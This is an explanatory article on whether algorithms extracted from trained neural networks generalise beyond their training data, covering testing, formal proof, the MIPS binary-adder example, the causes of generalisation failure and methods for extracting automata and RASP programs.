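# Does a Distilled Algorithm Work Beyond Its Training Data? Testing and Formal Proof

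## What a distilled algorithm is and what it means for one to generalise

A distilled algorithm is a program, an automaton or a set of rules that researchers have extracted from a trained neural network. The network learns a task, such as adding two numbers, from examples, and extraction rewrites the learned procedure as ordinary code that a person can read and run without the network. The main attraction is that the code is readable. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether it will correctly add a pair it has never processed. Reading a dozen lines of Python is more likely to answer that question. But readable code can be right on every training example and still be wrong elsewhere, so the claim that a distilled algorithm works beyond its training data needs its own evidence, either from running the program on further inputs or from proving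 a theorem about it.

### Learning from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a set of examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with the next batch. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) attribute the power of neural networks to the fact that the loss changes smoothly as the weights change, so there is always information about which way to move them next. A search through all possible Python programs has no such information to guide it.

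A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a network generalises, since a network that had merely memorised them would score just as well. Developers therefore test networks on examples kept out of training, called held-out test data. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks for 10,000 or 20,000 steps with 4,096 examples in a batch, then measured accuracy on test batches of 65,536. They dropped every task on which no network reached 100%. That is a demanding filter, but a test batch may still cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Two ten-bit binary numbers, for example, can form 1,048,576 pairs, and one batch covers at most a sixteenth of them.

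### Turning weights into code

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithm extraction" for producing a runnable program from a model's trained weights, without a human-written program as a target. The idea has a long history. The journal version of the Michaud paper, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), cites earlier work on extracting finite state machines from networks. A finite state machine is a device with a fixed list of states and a table of rules for moving between them.

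An extracted program can be wrong because the network learned the wrong procedure or because the extraction garbled the right one. Zhang and colleagues extracted a program for adding binary numbers that scored 0.99 on the test set, where the earlier method of Michaud's group had scored 1.00. A program that gets one sum in a hundred wrong does not correctly implement addition. Researchers call the agreement between an extracted program and its network fidelity. A program can have perfect fidelity and still be incorrect, because the network's own answers may be wrong.

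Algorithm distillation differs from knowledge distillation, a much more common technique with a confusingly similar name. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually because the teacher is too slow or needs too much memory to run on a phone, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the method to work on image classification by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and describes its current use on language models, in which developers sample worked reasoning from a leading model and train a smaller one on it. The result is another neural network, as hard to read as any other, whereas algorithm extraction produces code.

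### Three strengths of generalisation

Generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs that played no part in training. Veličković and Blundell (2021) express the main concern in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* when they ask, "will it work in a new situation?" New situations vary widely in difficulty, so a claim of generalisation is hard to judge without knowing which situations it covers.

The weakest claim is in-distribution generalisation. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the developer drew the training examples, for instance "pick two ten-bit numbers at random". A system generalises in distribution if it does well on fresh draws from that distribution. Tests on held-out data normally measure this as an average, so inputs that the distribution rarely produces hardly count. For example, when adding two random 64-bit numbers, a carry that starts in the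 lowest position and passes through every other position occurs in one pair out of 2<sup>65</sup>, or about 37 billion billion. A network that always got this case wrong would pass any random test of practical size.

Out-of-range generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that are longer, larger or rarer than the training examples. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the most frequent character, at least one network generalised to the longer inputs. The researchers also tried to extract a program from the networks. This worked for the length-generalising networks on all eight tasks and failed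 for every network that did not generalise. On a second set of tasks, recognising formal languages, extraction worked for 9 of the 14 languages that showed length generalisation and for none of the 3 that did not. Extraction counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. It looks as though a short program can be extracted mainly when the network contains one. Even so, a good score on lengths up to 150 does not establish correct behaviour at length 1,000, which needs a separate argument.

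The strongest claim is whole-domain correctness, which means that the system gives the right output on every input in a declared domain, the exact set of inputs for which someone asserts that it works. Textbook algorithms routinely come with this guarantee. Veličković and Blundell describe its usual form as a precondition, which fixes what the algorithm may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which fixes what it then guarantees about its output. A sorting algorithm, for example, may assume a finite list of integers and guarantee the same integers in ascending order. In their account, neural networks offer no comparable guarantee, even for sorting lists of a single length. Exactness is still a research goal for networks. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* notes that networks trained on discrete operations fail to generalise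 perfectly, and shows that a large enough ensemble of very simple, idealised networks can learn binary addition exactly, with high probability.

The value of whole-domain correctness depends on what the domain includes. A program can be right on every pair of ten-bit numbers and still fail on eleven-bit numbers. If a particular use involves longer inputs, a modest test on them can be more informative than a complete guarantee over a domain that excludes them.

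### Testing and formal verification

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking each result against a specification, a precise statement of what the output must be or which properties it must have. An input that fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that the system does not meet its specification. A pass shows only that the system meets the specification on that input, so any claim about untested inputs is an inference. No inference is needed if the domain is small enough to test every input. An ordinary computer can run a short adder on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, but there are 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test. Tegmark and Omohundro have this gap between tested and untested inputs in mind when they call passing evaluations for known risks necessary but not sufficient for safety.

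Formal verification is a mathematical proof, normally checked by a computer, that a system meets its specification on every input in the declared domain. The proof is based on the program's text instead of a test of each input. For example, it can show that each pass through a loop does the right thing whatever values come in. It can therefore cover more inputs than any machine could run, or infinitely many. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but checking it is mechanical, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker for the formal language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python. Before anything can be proved, the program must have a definite meaning, and the specification and domain must be stated exactly. The proof establishes nothing about a property that the specification leaves out.

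### Tegmark's proposal: learn, extract, prove

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to popularise the idea of combining extraction with proof to get guarantees about machine-learned behaviour. In September 2023 he and Steve Omohundro argued that the black box "helps for learning, not for execution". Training needs the smooth slope that a neural network provides, but once the network has learned a good algorithm, conventional software could run it as efficiently, so one can discard the network. Tegmark and Omohundro saw two routes to the replacement code. An AI system could write it directly, or a second AI system with full access to the first one's weights could study them and convert what it found into verified code. They worried that a system might need to be as capable as a human across the board before it could put all its own know-how into code,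 which would be too late for safety purposes. The second route avoids waiting for such a system.

Tegmark (2023), in the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, called the second system an "AI neuroscientist" and presented a small demonstration done with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic procedure to turn it into Python, and proved the result correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to Tegmark, the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever", not just those in the training set.

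Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, questioned that last step, asking how anyone could prove that an extracted function adds all numbers correctly without already having an addition function to compare it with. He answered that one does not strictly need the function, but does need to know exactly which properties a correct adder must have. Arithmetic already defines those properties for addition, but this also means that the demonstration succeeded on a task for which a correct program was already known to exist. The demonstration is interesting for its method, and whether that method can be extended to powerful AI systems is a separate dispute. In a later talk, Tegmark emphasised "vericoding", in which AI systems write formally verified code.

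### The running example: a binary adder

The full account of the adder is in the paper by Michaud and colleagues, who call their extraction method MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 small tasks. The network in question is a recurrent one: it reads its input one position at a time and carries a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each position to the next. For binary addition the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what one would expect if the network were keeping track of two bits. Here is the program that MIPS wrote, with descriptive names in place of its single letters and a few redundant assignments removed:

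```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        output = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        answer.append(output)
    return answer
```

The inputs `s` and `t` are the two numbers to be added, each a list of ten bits with the lowest bit first. On each pass through the loop, the program adds the current bits, `s[i]` and `t[i]`, to `carry` (`b` in the original), which holds the carry from the previous position. It appends the resulting bit, `output` (originally `a`), to `answer`. The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so `output` is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The new carry is true, which Python treats as 1, when at least two of them are 1. The new carry and `output` are the left and right digits of the three bits' sum in binary. This is the column addition children learn, done in base two, and engineers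 call it a ripple-carry adder.

In the sum 3 + 7, written in binary with the lowest bit first, 3 is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 7 is 1, 1, 1, 0, each followed by zeros.

| Pass (`i`) | Carry in | Bit of 3 (`s[i]`) | Bit of 7 (`t[i]`) | Total | Output bit (`output`) | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
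| 4 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output column is 0, 1, 0, 1, followed by zeros. The second position represents 2 and the fourth represents 8, so the output is 10, which is correct.

The listing also shows why the declared domain matters. The loop runs ten times because the number 10 is written into its first line. Given 1,024 + 0, the program reads ten zeros from each number, misses the eleventh bit of 1,024, and returns zero with no error message. The carry rule is correct at any length, so replacing the 10 with the length of the input would fix this. A sum can also be too big for the ten output bits. For 1,023 + 1, the program discards the last carry and returns zero, which is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right for the fixed-width addition that computer hardware performs, where ten-bit numbers wrap round at 1,024. Michaud and colleagues write that their proof covers "any" binary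 numbers, but the theorem they checked with Dafny concerns ten-bit inputs and wrap-around addition.

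## Why a system that fits its training examples can fail on other inputs

The network behind the binary adder could have fitted all its training data yet learned something other than addition. At least five things can cause such a failure, and turning the network into code fixes only one of them, the build-up of small numerical errors.

### Many rules fit the same examples

In ordinary binary addition, a carry can pass through any number of positions. A "ten-position rule" calculates the carry into each position from only the ten positions just below it. With numbers of up to ten bits, no carry depends on more than ten positions, so the two rules agree on all 1,048,576 pairs. With eleven-bit numbers, they can give different answers. In 2,047 + 1, the carry into the twelfth position starts at the lowest bit, eleven positions below. The ten-position rule ignores that bit when it calculates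 this carry, so it returns 0 instead of 2,048.

No amount of ten-bit data can distinguish these two rules, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, random starting weights and training method, which researchers together call its inductive bias.

In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules. They balance, meaning they have as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the models eight-letter openings that already broke the second rule and checked whether the completed strings balanced. No training string began that way, so the training data did not show how to complete these openings. Models trained in the ordinary way balanced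 43.7% of the strings, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers also trained one model with extra data that encouraged balancing and another with extra data that discouraged it. All three kinds of model reached the same minimal test loss, but they balanced very different shares of the strings.

Training examples can also rule out some rules without determining the correct one. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a network learned chains of two operations on bits, with one pair of operations left out of training. Whichever pair was missing, the network got 88–94% of the familiar chains right, but its accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28.2% to 73.2% across four cases. The worst case involved a right shift, which discards the lowest bit. Several inputs then give the same output, and an approximate version of the operation fits the training data about as well as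 the true one.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the number of random examples needed to tell two rules apart. If the rules disagree on a random input with probability p, any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples will misidentify at least one of the rules at least a quarter of the time, essentially because it may never see an input on which they differ. For example, the rules "the left number is larger" and "the left number is at least as large" disagree only when the numbers are equal. For random 64-bit numbers, this has probability 2<sup>−64</sup>, so the limit is 2<sup>63</sup> examples, or about 9 billion billion.

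Choosing the examples makes a large difference, because a teacher can include a pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues prove that 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are enough to teach any linear rule on d-bit inputs to a maximum-margin classifier, a simple type of learner. For two 64-bit numbers (d = 128), that is 258 examples. They expect an ordinary neural network to do very poorly with so few.

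### Training rewards average performance

Statistical learning theory does offer a guarantee. Let a developer draw n examples independently from the training distribution, and let the learner find a rule that fits them all. For linear classifiers, which divide d-dimensional inputs with a flat boundary, and provided that some such boundary really is the right answer, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

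error on a new input ≤ C · d · log(n/δ) / n

Here C is a constant, and "error" means the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw from the same distribution. The error shrinks quickly as n grows, for any distribution, and the learner needs only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs as examples. Other families of rules have similar bounds.

Like a score on held-out data, the guarantee concerns average error, so rare inputs have little effect on it. It covers every input only if the permitted error is smaller than the probability of the least likely input. For uniformly drawn pairs of ten-bit numbers, the error must be below one in 1,048,576. For 64-bit pairs, it must be below 2<sup>−128</sup>, which no practical number of examples will achieve. György and colleagues call correctness on every input "exact learning" and argue that developers of reasoning systems should aim for it directly.

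An early demonstration used addition. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. The paper reported that the network learned binary addition and multiplication and generalised to inputs much longer than those it was trained on. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) looked for the limits of this generalisation. Models trained on 20-digit numbers correctly added more than 99% of much longer random pairs, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure.

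However, a carry in random binary numbers runs for k positions with probability 2<sup>−k</sup>, so random tests almost never include one much longer than 20 positions. When Price and colleagues constructed sums with longer carries, the models typically failed. A twenty-position version of the rule above would behave the same way, and it would get only about one random pair of 64-bit numbers in 100,000 wrong. Adding long carries to the training data did not help much, because a carry in 20-digit numbers can run for at most 20 positions. The models then usually handled carries of 20 positions but not 30.

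The random starting point also affected how well a model generalized. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. In multiplication, one model multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2. Averaging several models could remove failures like this because they differed from seed to seed, but all the models failed on long carries.

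### Shortcuts that hold in the training data

A shortcut is a cue that tends to accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts using BERT, a Transformer language model, and small logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed some facts about Alice and some if-then rules, and BERT had to decide whether a further statement about her followed. The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. In "rules first", they picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In "answers first", they assigned true or false to each statement, then picked facts and rules to match. Either method could produce any puzzle in the set they had defined. They generated 560,000 examples with each method and divided them between training and testing.

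| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy, 0 reasoning steps | 2 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 69.2% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The laws of logic are the same in every row, so the accuracy of a model that had learned them would not depend on which method produced the puzzle.

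One available cue was the number of rules. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so "true" becomes more likely as the list gets longer. Careful data collection does not remove this cue, because it follows from logic. When the researchers balanced it out, many other cues remained. Training on a mixture of both kinds of puzzle brought accuracy back to nearly 100% on that mixture for the easier puzzles. Accuracy then fell to 55.2% on six-step puzzles made with a slightly changed version of the answers-first method.

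The same researchers showed that the network was large enough for the task by setting BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle in the space. Training may not even preserve such a solution. György and colleagues cite a result by Van den Broeck in which a Transformer started with perfect weights for a logic problem and lost its exactness when trained further on examples. A faithful extraction from a network like the trained BERT would copy the shortcut into the program, though someone reading the code might notice a line that counts rules.

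### Small numerical errors grow

A network computes with real numbers, so a carry that should be 1 may come out as 0.99. This is harmless if each step pulls the value back towards 1. But if each step increases the error by 5% and the training examples are ten steps long, an error of 0.01 will still be below 0.02 at the end, and a test at that length won't reveal the problem. At step 81 the error passes 0.5, and the network begins to treat the carry as 0.

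The experimental evidence for drift is less direct than for the other causes. The Neural GPU clips some of its internal values at a fixed limit, which its designers hoped would make it behave more digitally. Price and colleagues trained it with and without clipping, using 15 random seeds on each of 13 tasks. In the medium-sized version, 99% of runs fitted the training data either way. With clipping, 53% also generalised to much longer inputs, against 45% without. We would expect such a difference if drift caused some of the failures, but the difference is modest and clipping may help in other ways.

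Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, went further and removed the network's internal memory. Their network kept its working data in external storage, which it changed only through discrete instructions, such as "swap these two items". They credit this design with preventing errors from accumulating over runs of millions of steps.

Extraction has the same effect. In the extracted adder, `carry` is exactly 0 or 1 on every pass, however many passes there are.

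### An opponent can search for the inputs that fail

A small average error is reassuring only if nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

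The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same strategy also works against other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

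- **Training on the known attack.** KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker then never won, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92%. Against KataGo's May 2024 network, a newer attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final attacker won 42% of games at the same depth of search. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
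- **A different type of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision Transformer, in case the architecture was to blame. Ring attacks beat that as well.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human who has learned to defend against one has little trouble with the rest. The defended networks had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning the general idea, so the original problem of generalisation remained. Testers can look for such failures with the same kind of search, and some methods of extracting automata also produce counterexamples as they run.

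### When a network does learn a rule that extends

Some networks do learn the general rule from their examples. The best-known case is modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at a fixed number. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks could memorise their training examples on tasks of this sort, do badly on the remaining examples for a long time, and then, with much more training, get those right too. They called this grokking. Reizinger and colleagues describe such switches from memorising to generalising as rare. The domain is also small. With wrap-around at 97 there are only 9,409 pairs, few enough to check them all, and the network cannot represent larger numbers.

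A system's design and training can make a general rule easier to learn. Li and colleagues first trained a sorting network that took in comparisons between all pairs of items at once. Trained on lists of 10 to 20 items, it sorted every test list of 10 or 20, but only 72% of lists of five and none of 40 or more. Their redesigned network, which looked at a few positions at a time and moved pointers along the list, sorted every test list, up to 1,000 items. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), trained models made no mistakes on long, highly symmetrical sums, the kind the Neural GPU got wrong, at any length the researchers could test. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) found that a Transformer can extend one task to longer inputs if it is trained at the same time on longer examples of a related task.

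Training for longer does not reliably fix the problem, despite grokking. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), Transformers trained in the usual way handled longer texts best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps, then got worse. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the decline.

Researchers can now predict some of the successes. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting earlier symbols and comparing the counts, can express a given regular language (a set of strings that a finite state machine can recognise). They trained Transformers on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Performance stayed nearly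 perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages that C-RASP can express, and collapsed soon after 50 symbols for the others. These results are for the best of up to five successful runs per language, so a typical run may do worse.

C-RASP cannot express a "flip-flop", a memory that one symbol sets, another resets and the rest leave unchanged. The carry in binary addition is a flip-flop, because two 1s set it, two 0s reset it, and a 1 with a 0 leaves it unchanged. This theory therefore implies that a Transformer that reads the numbers one column at a time, with no separate signal for position, should fail to extend addition to longer numbers. The recurrent network from which Michaud's group extracted their adder suits the task much better because it passes its state directly from one position to the next.

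Even when a Transformer can extend a rule to longer inputs, its developer needs to know how long the training examples must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves that, for some simple Transformers, training examples are long enough once the network's behaviour on shorter inputs can simulate its behaviour on longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained on 15-digit addition could not add 20-digit numbers, but training on 30 digits could be enough for 60.

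The same paper proves that no general formula can give a sufficient length for idealised Transformers with two or more layers. For any equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. This program differs from one that rejects every string exactly when the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation has one. So no algorithm can calculate the length up to which one must check strings before concluding that two such programs agree.

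*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves that if two Transformers without position signals use fixed-precision numbers, as they do on real hardware, and agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. As such a network reads, its internal state can move forward through a limited series of stages but never return to an earlier one, so long enough strings reveal everything it can do. The required length may be enormous, and the theorem guarantees nothing if the examples are shorter. If they are only slightly longer, random examples so rarely reveal the last stages that the number needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the length. Making the examples somewhat longer can therefore help far more than adding more short ones.

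## Extracting the algorithm and checking that it matches the network

Extraction methods suit different kinds of network and fail in different ways. After extracting a program, the user must check how closely it matches the network and decide which of the two to use.

### How MIPS turns a network into Python

MIPS, the method behind the binary adder, works on recurrent networks with two parts. One part, f, calculates the new hidden state from the previous hidden state and the current input. The other, g, calculates the output from the hidden state:

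h<sub>i</sub> = f(h<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)

y<sub>i</sub> = g(h<sub>i</sub>)

A program with a loop has the same structure, with variables in place of the hidden state. To write that program, MIPS needs formulas for f and g and the set of values the hidden state can take.

Michaud and colleagues first look for the smallest network that can do the task, because its algorithm should be easier to find. They define a network's size by the length of its hidden state and the width and depth of f and of g. This gives about 75 million combinations, which they ranked by size, with shallow networks first. At each rank it tries, the search trains five networks from different random starting weights. It jumps up the ranking until one network reaches 100% accuracy on a test batch, then repeatedly halves the remaining range to find the lowest rank that succeeds. For binary addition, the resulting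 network had a hidden state of two numbers. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one number, and the most any task needed was 81.

Even a tiny network's weights look random because many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, and training settles on one of them more or less by chance. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving the weights that multiply it leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS simplifies the weights with five transformations, the last of which rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

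The benefit is clearest for a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers it has read. Without the simplification, Michaud and colleagues got a program with this loop, where `x` is the current number:

```python
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
y = -next_d + 483
```

With it, they got this:

```python
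next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
y = next_a + next_b + next_c + next_d + next_e
```

Both give the right answers with suitable starting values, but only the second makes it obvious why. It stores the five most recent numbers and adds them up.

Next, MIPS runs the network on the training examples and records its hidden states. If they form clusters, as the adder's did, each cluster can stand for a combination of bits. The network doesn't show which combination each cluster stands for, so MIPS tries every labelling and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. The adder's four clusters have 24 possible labellings. In the one MIPS chose, one bit is the output and the other is the carry. This approach works only for a few bits, because three bits can produce eight clusters, which have 40,320 labellings, and four bits can produce sixteen, which have about 21 trillion.

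If the network has learned to work with integers, its hidden states lie at evenly spaced points. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The spacing is the largest number that divides all the gaps exactly, which is 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works even though the value 4.7, which would stand for 3, never came up. The starting point is arbitrary, so subtracting 1.7 instead, which gives 0, 1, 3 and 4, would work just as well.

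Real hidden states are noisy, so gaps such as 1.49 and 3.02 may have no useful common divisor. MIPS therefore treats small remainders as zero when it looks for the divisor. It tries a range of cut-offs for "small" and keeps the one that gives the most compact description of the data. When the hidden state has several numbers, it applies the same idea to areas and volumes.

The spacing depends on which states the examples produce. If the only values had been 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7, the method would have found a spacing of 3. If a later input led to 3.2, the program would have no integer for that value because it falls between 1.7 and 4.7.

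Once each hidden state has a label, f and g become lookup tables. The adder's table for f has 16 rows, one for each combination of two state bits and two input bits. MIPS then searches for a short formula that reproduces each table. For bits, a formula always exists, because joining the conditions for the rows that give 1 with "or" produces one. If the result depends only on how many of the bits are 1, MIPS also tries a formula that uses the sum of the bits. The adder's carry rule, `carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1`, has this form.

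For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If the rule isn't linear, it searches all formulas of up to six symbols and accepts one that matches 100 data points. If it finds none, it inserts a placeholder, and the resulting program runs but gives wrong answers. So getting a program from MIPS does not mean that the extraction worked.

### What MIPS could and could not extract

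MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, meaning that it produced a program with 100% accuracy. Its success depended heavily on the kind of formula the task required:

| Formula required | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on integers | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean, on bits | 14 | 10 |
| Other integer formula | 28 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7, although the networks had learned all of them.

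The researchers had already dropped the tasks that no network learned, so the score measures only extraction. The success rate for learning and extraction together would be lower. A network counted as having learned a task if it reached 100% accuracy on a single test batch, so one that makes rare mistakes could still qualify. For example, a network that gets one input in 65,536 wrong would pass a batch of that size about 37% of the time.

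Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model. It solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved 19. GPT-4 Turbo received only one input list and one output list, each of ten numbers, and had three attempts, whereas each network had trained on tens of millions of examples. Language models have also improved a lot since that test in January 2024. The comparison does show that extraction can find programs without learning from human-written code, which was closer to the researchers' purpose.

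They identified two main reasons for failure, one of which is noise. If noise blurs the hidden states, MIPS assigns some of them the wrong integer, which puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person could still recognise the formula from the table, but the wrong entries prevented MIPS from finding it. The network had passed its tests, so the fault was probably in the conversion to integers.

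The other is continuous computation. MIPS assumes that the hidden state takes separate values, like a program's integer variables. Networks that had to output the most frequent number so far stored information in quantities that vary smoothly, so their hidden states formed no clusters or evenly spaced points for MIPS to find. The researchers suggest that adding decimal variables to the extracted programs might fix this.

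### Extracting an automaton with queries and counterexamples

MIPS collects hidden states, then looks for a pattern in them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead use each provisional answer to choose which inputs to try next. Their method applies to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings, and it produces a deterministic finite automaton, a finite state machine that also accepts or rejects strings.

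The method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* can learn an automaton exactly if it has a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is right, with a counterexample if it isn't. A trained network can easily answer the first kind. The second would mean comparing the automaton and the network on infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues use an approximation:

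1. L\* runs the network on a selection of strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. The method builds a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. At first there is only one region.
3. It looks for a string on which the two automata disagree and runs the network on it.
4. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L\* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new one. If the rough automaton was wrong, the method splits a region in two.
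5. It repeats this until the automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified the string. But when the two automata agree, they may both differ from the network in the same way. Weiss and colleagues note that their method gives no guarantee against this.

The method extracted the correct automaton for each of seven simple, standard test languages in under two seconds, from networks with 100 hidden units per layer. It recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older method, which split each hidden unit's range of values in half, created at least 2<sup>50</sup> possible regions and could not finish in 1,000 seconds.

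The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign. It found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" soon after. Random sampling found nothing new in 400 seconds. The researchers write that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

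The method never produced a usable automaton from the email network. After 178 seconds it proposed one with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training set, and then it ran out of time. This is typical when a network has not learned the intended rule, because the automaton keeps growing to fit the network's peculiarities. The method is therefore suitable for extraction when a small automaton can describe the network's behavior, and it can be used to find errors even when no small automaton can do so.

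Checking binary addition is a suitable task. The network reads one column at a time, each containing a bit from each number and a bit from a proposed sum, and accepts if the sum is correct. With wrap-around addition, the ideal automaton has three states: carry 0, carry 1 and "already wrong".

### Recovering programs from Transformers

A Transformer uses attention rather than a hidden state passed from one position to the next. At each position, it calculates how much weight to give each earlier position and takes a weighted average of their information. Huang and colleagues translate Transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language with operations that correspond to these steps. One selects earlier positions, another averages what they contain, and a third applies a function at each position separately.

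The initial translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its internal values. It is very long because it has separate lines for every route information can take through the layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes lines that make little difference to the predictions and, where it can, replaces tables of numbers with named operations such as "previous position". This left three lines, which calculate how often each character occurs, use the frequencies as scores, and output the character with the highest score. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task went from 56 lines to three.

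Some of the extracted programs are less readable. The sorting program, for example, still contains a function that the method couldn't name, and the researchers had to work out what it did by running it on sample inputs.

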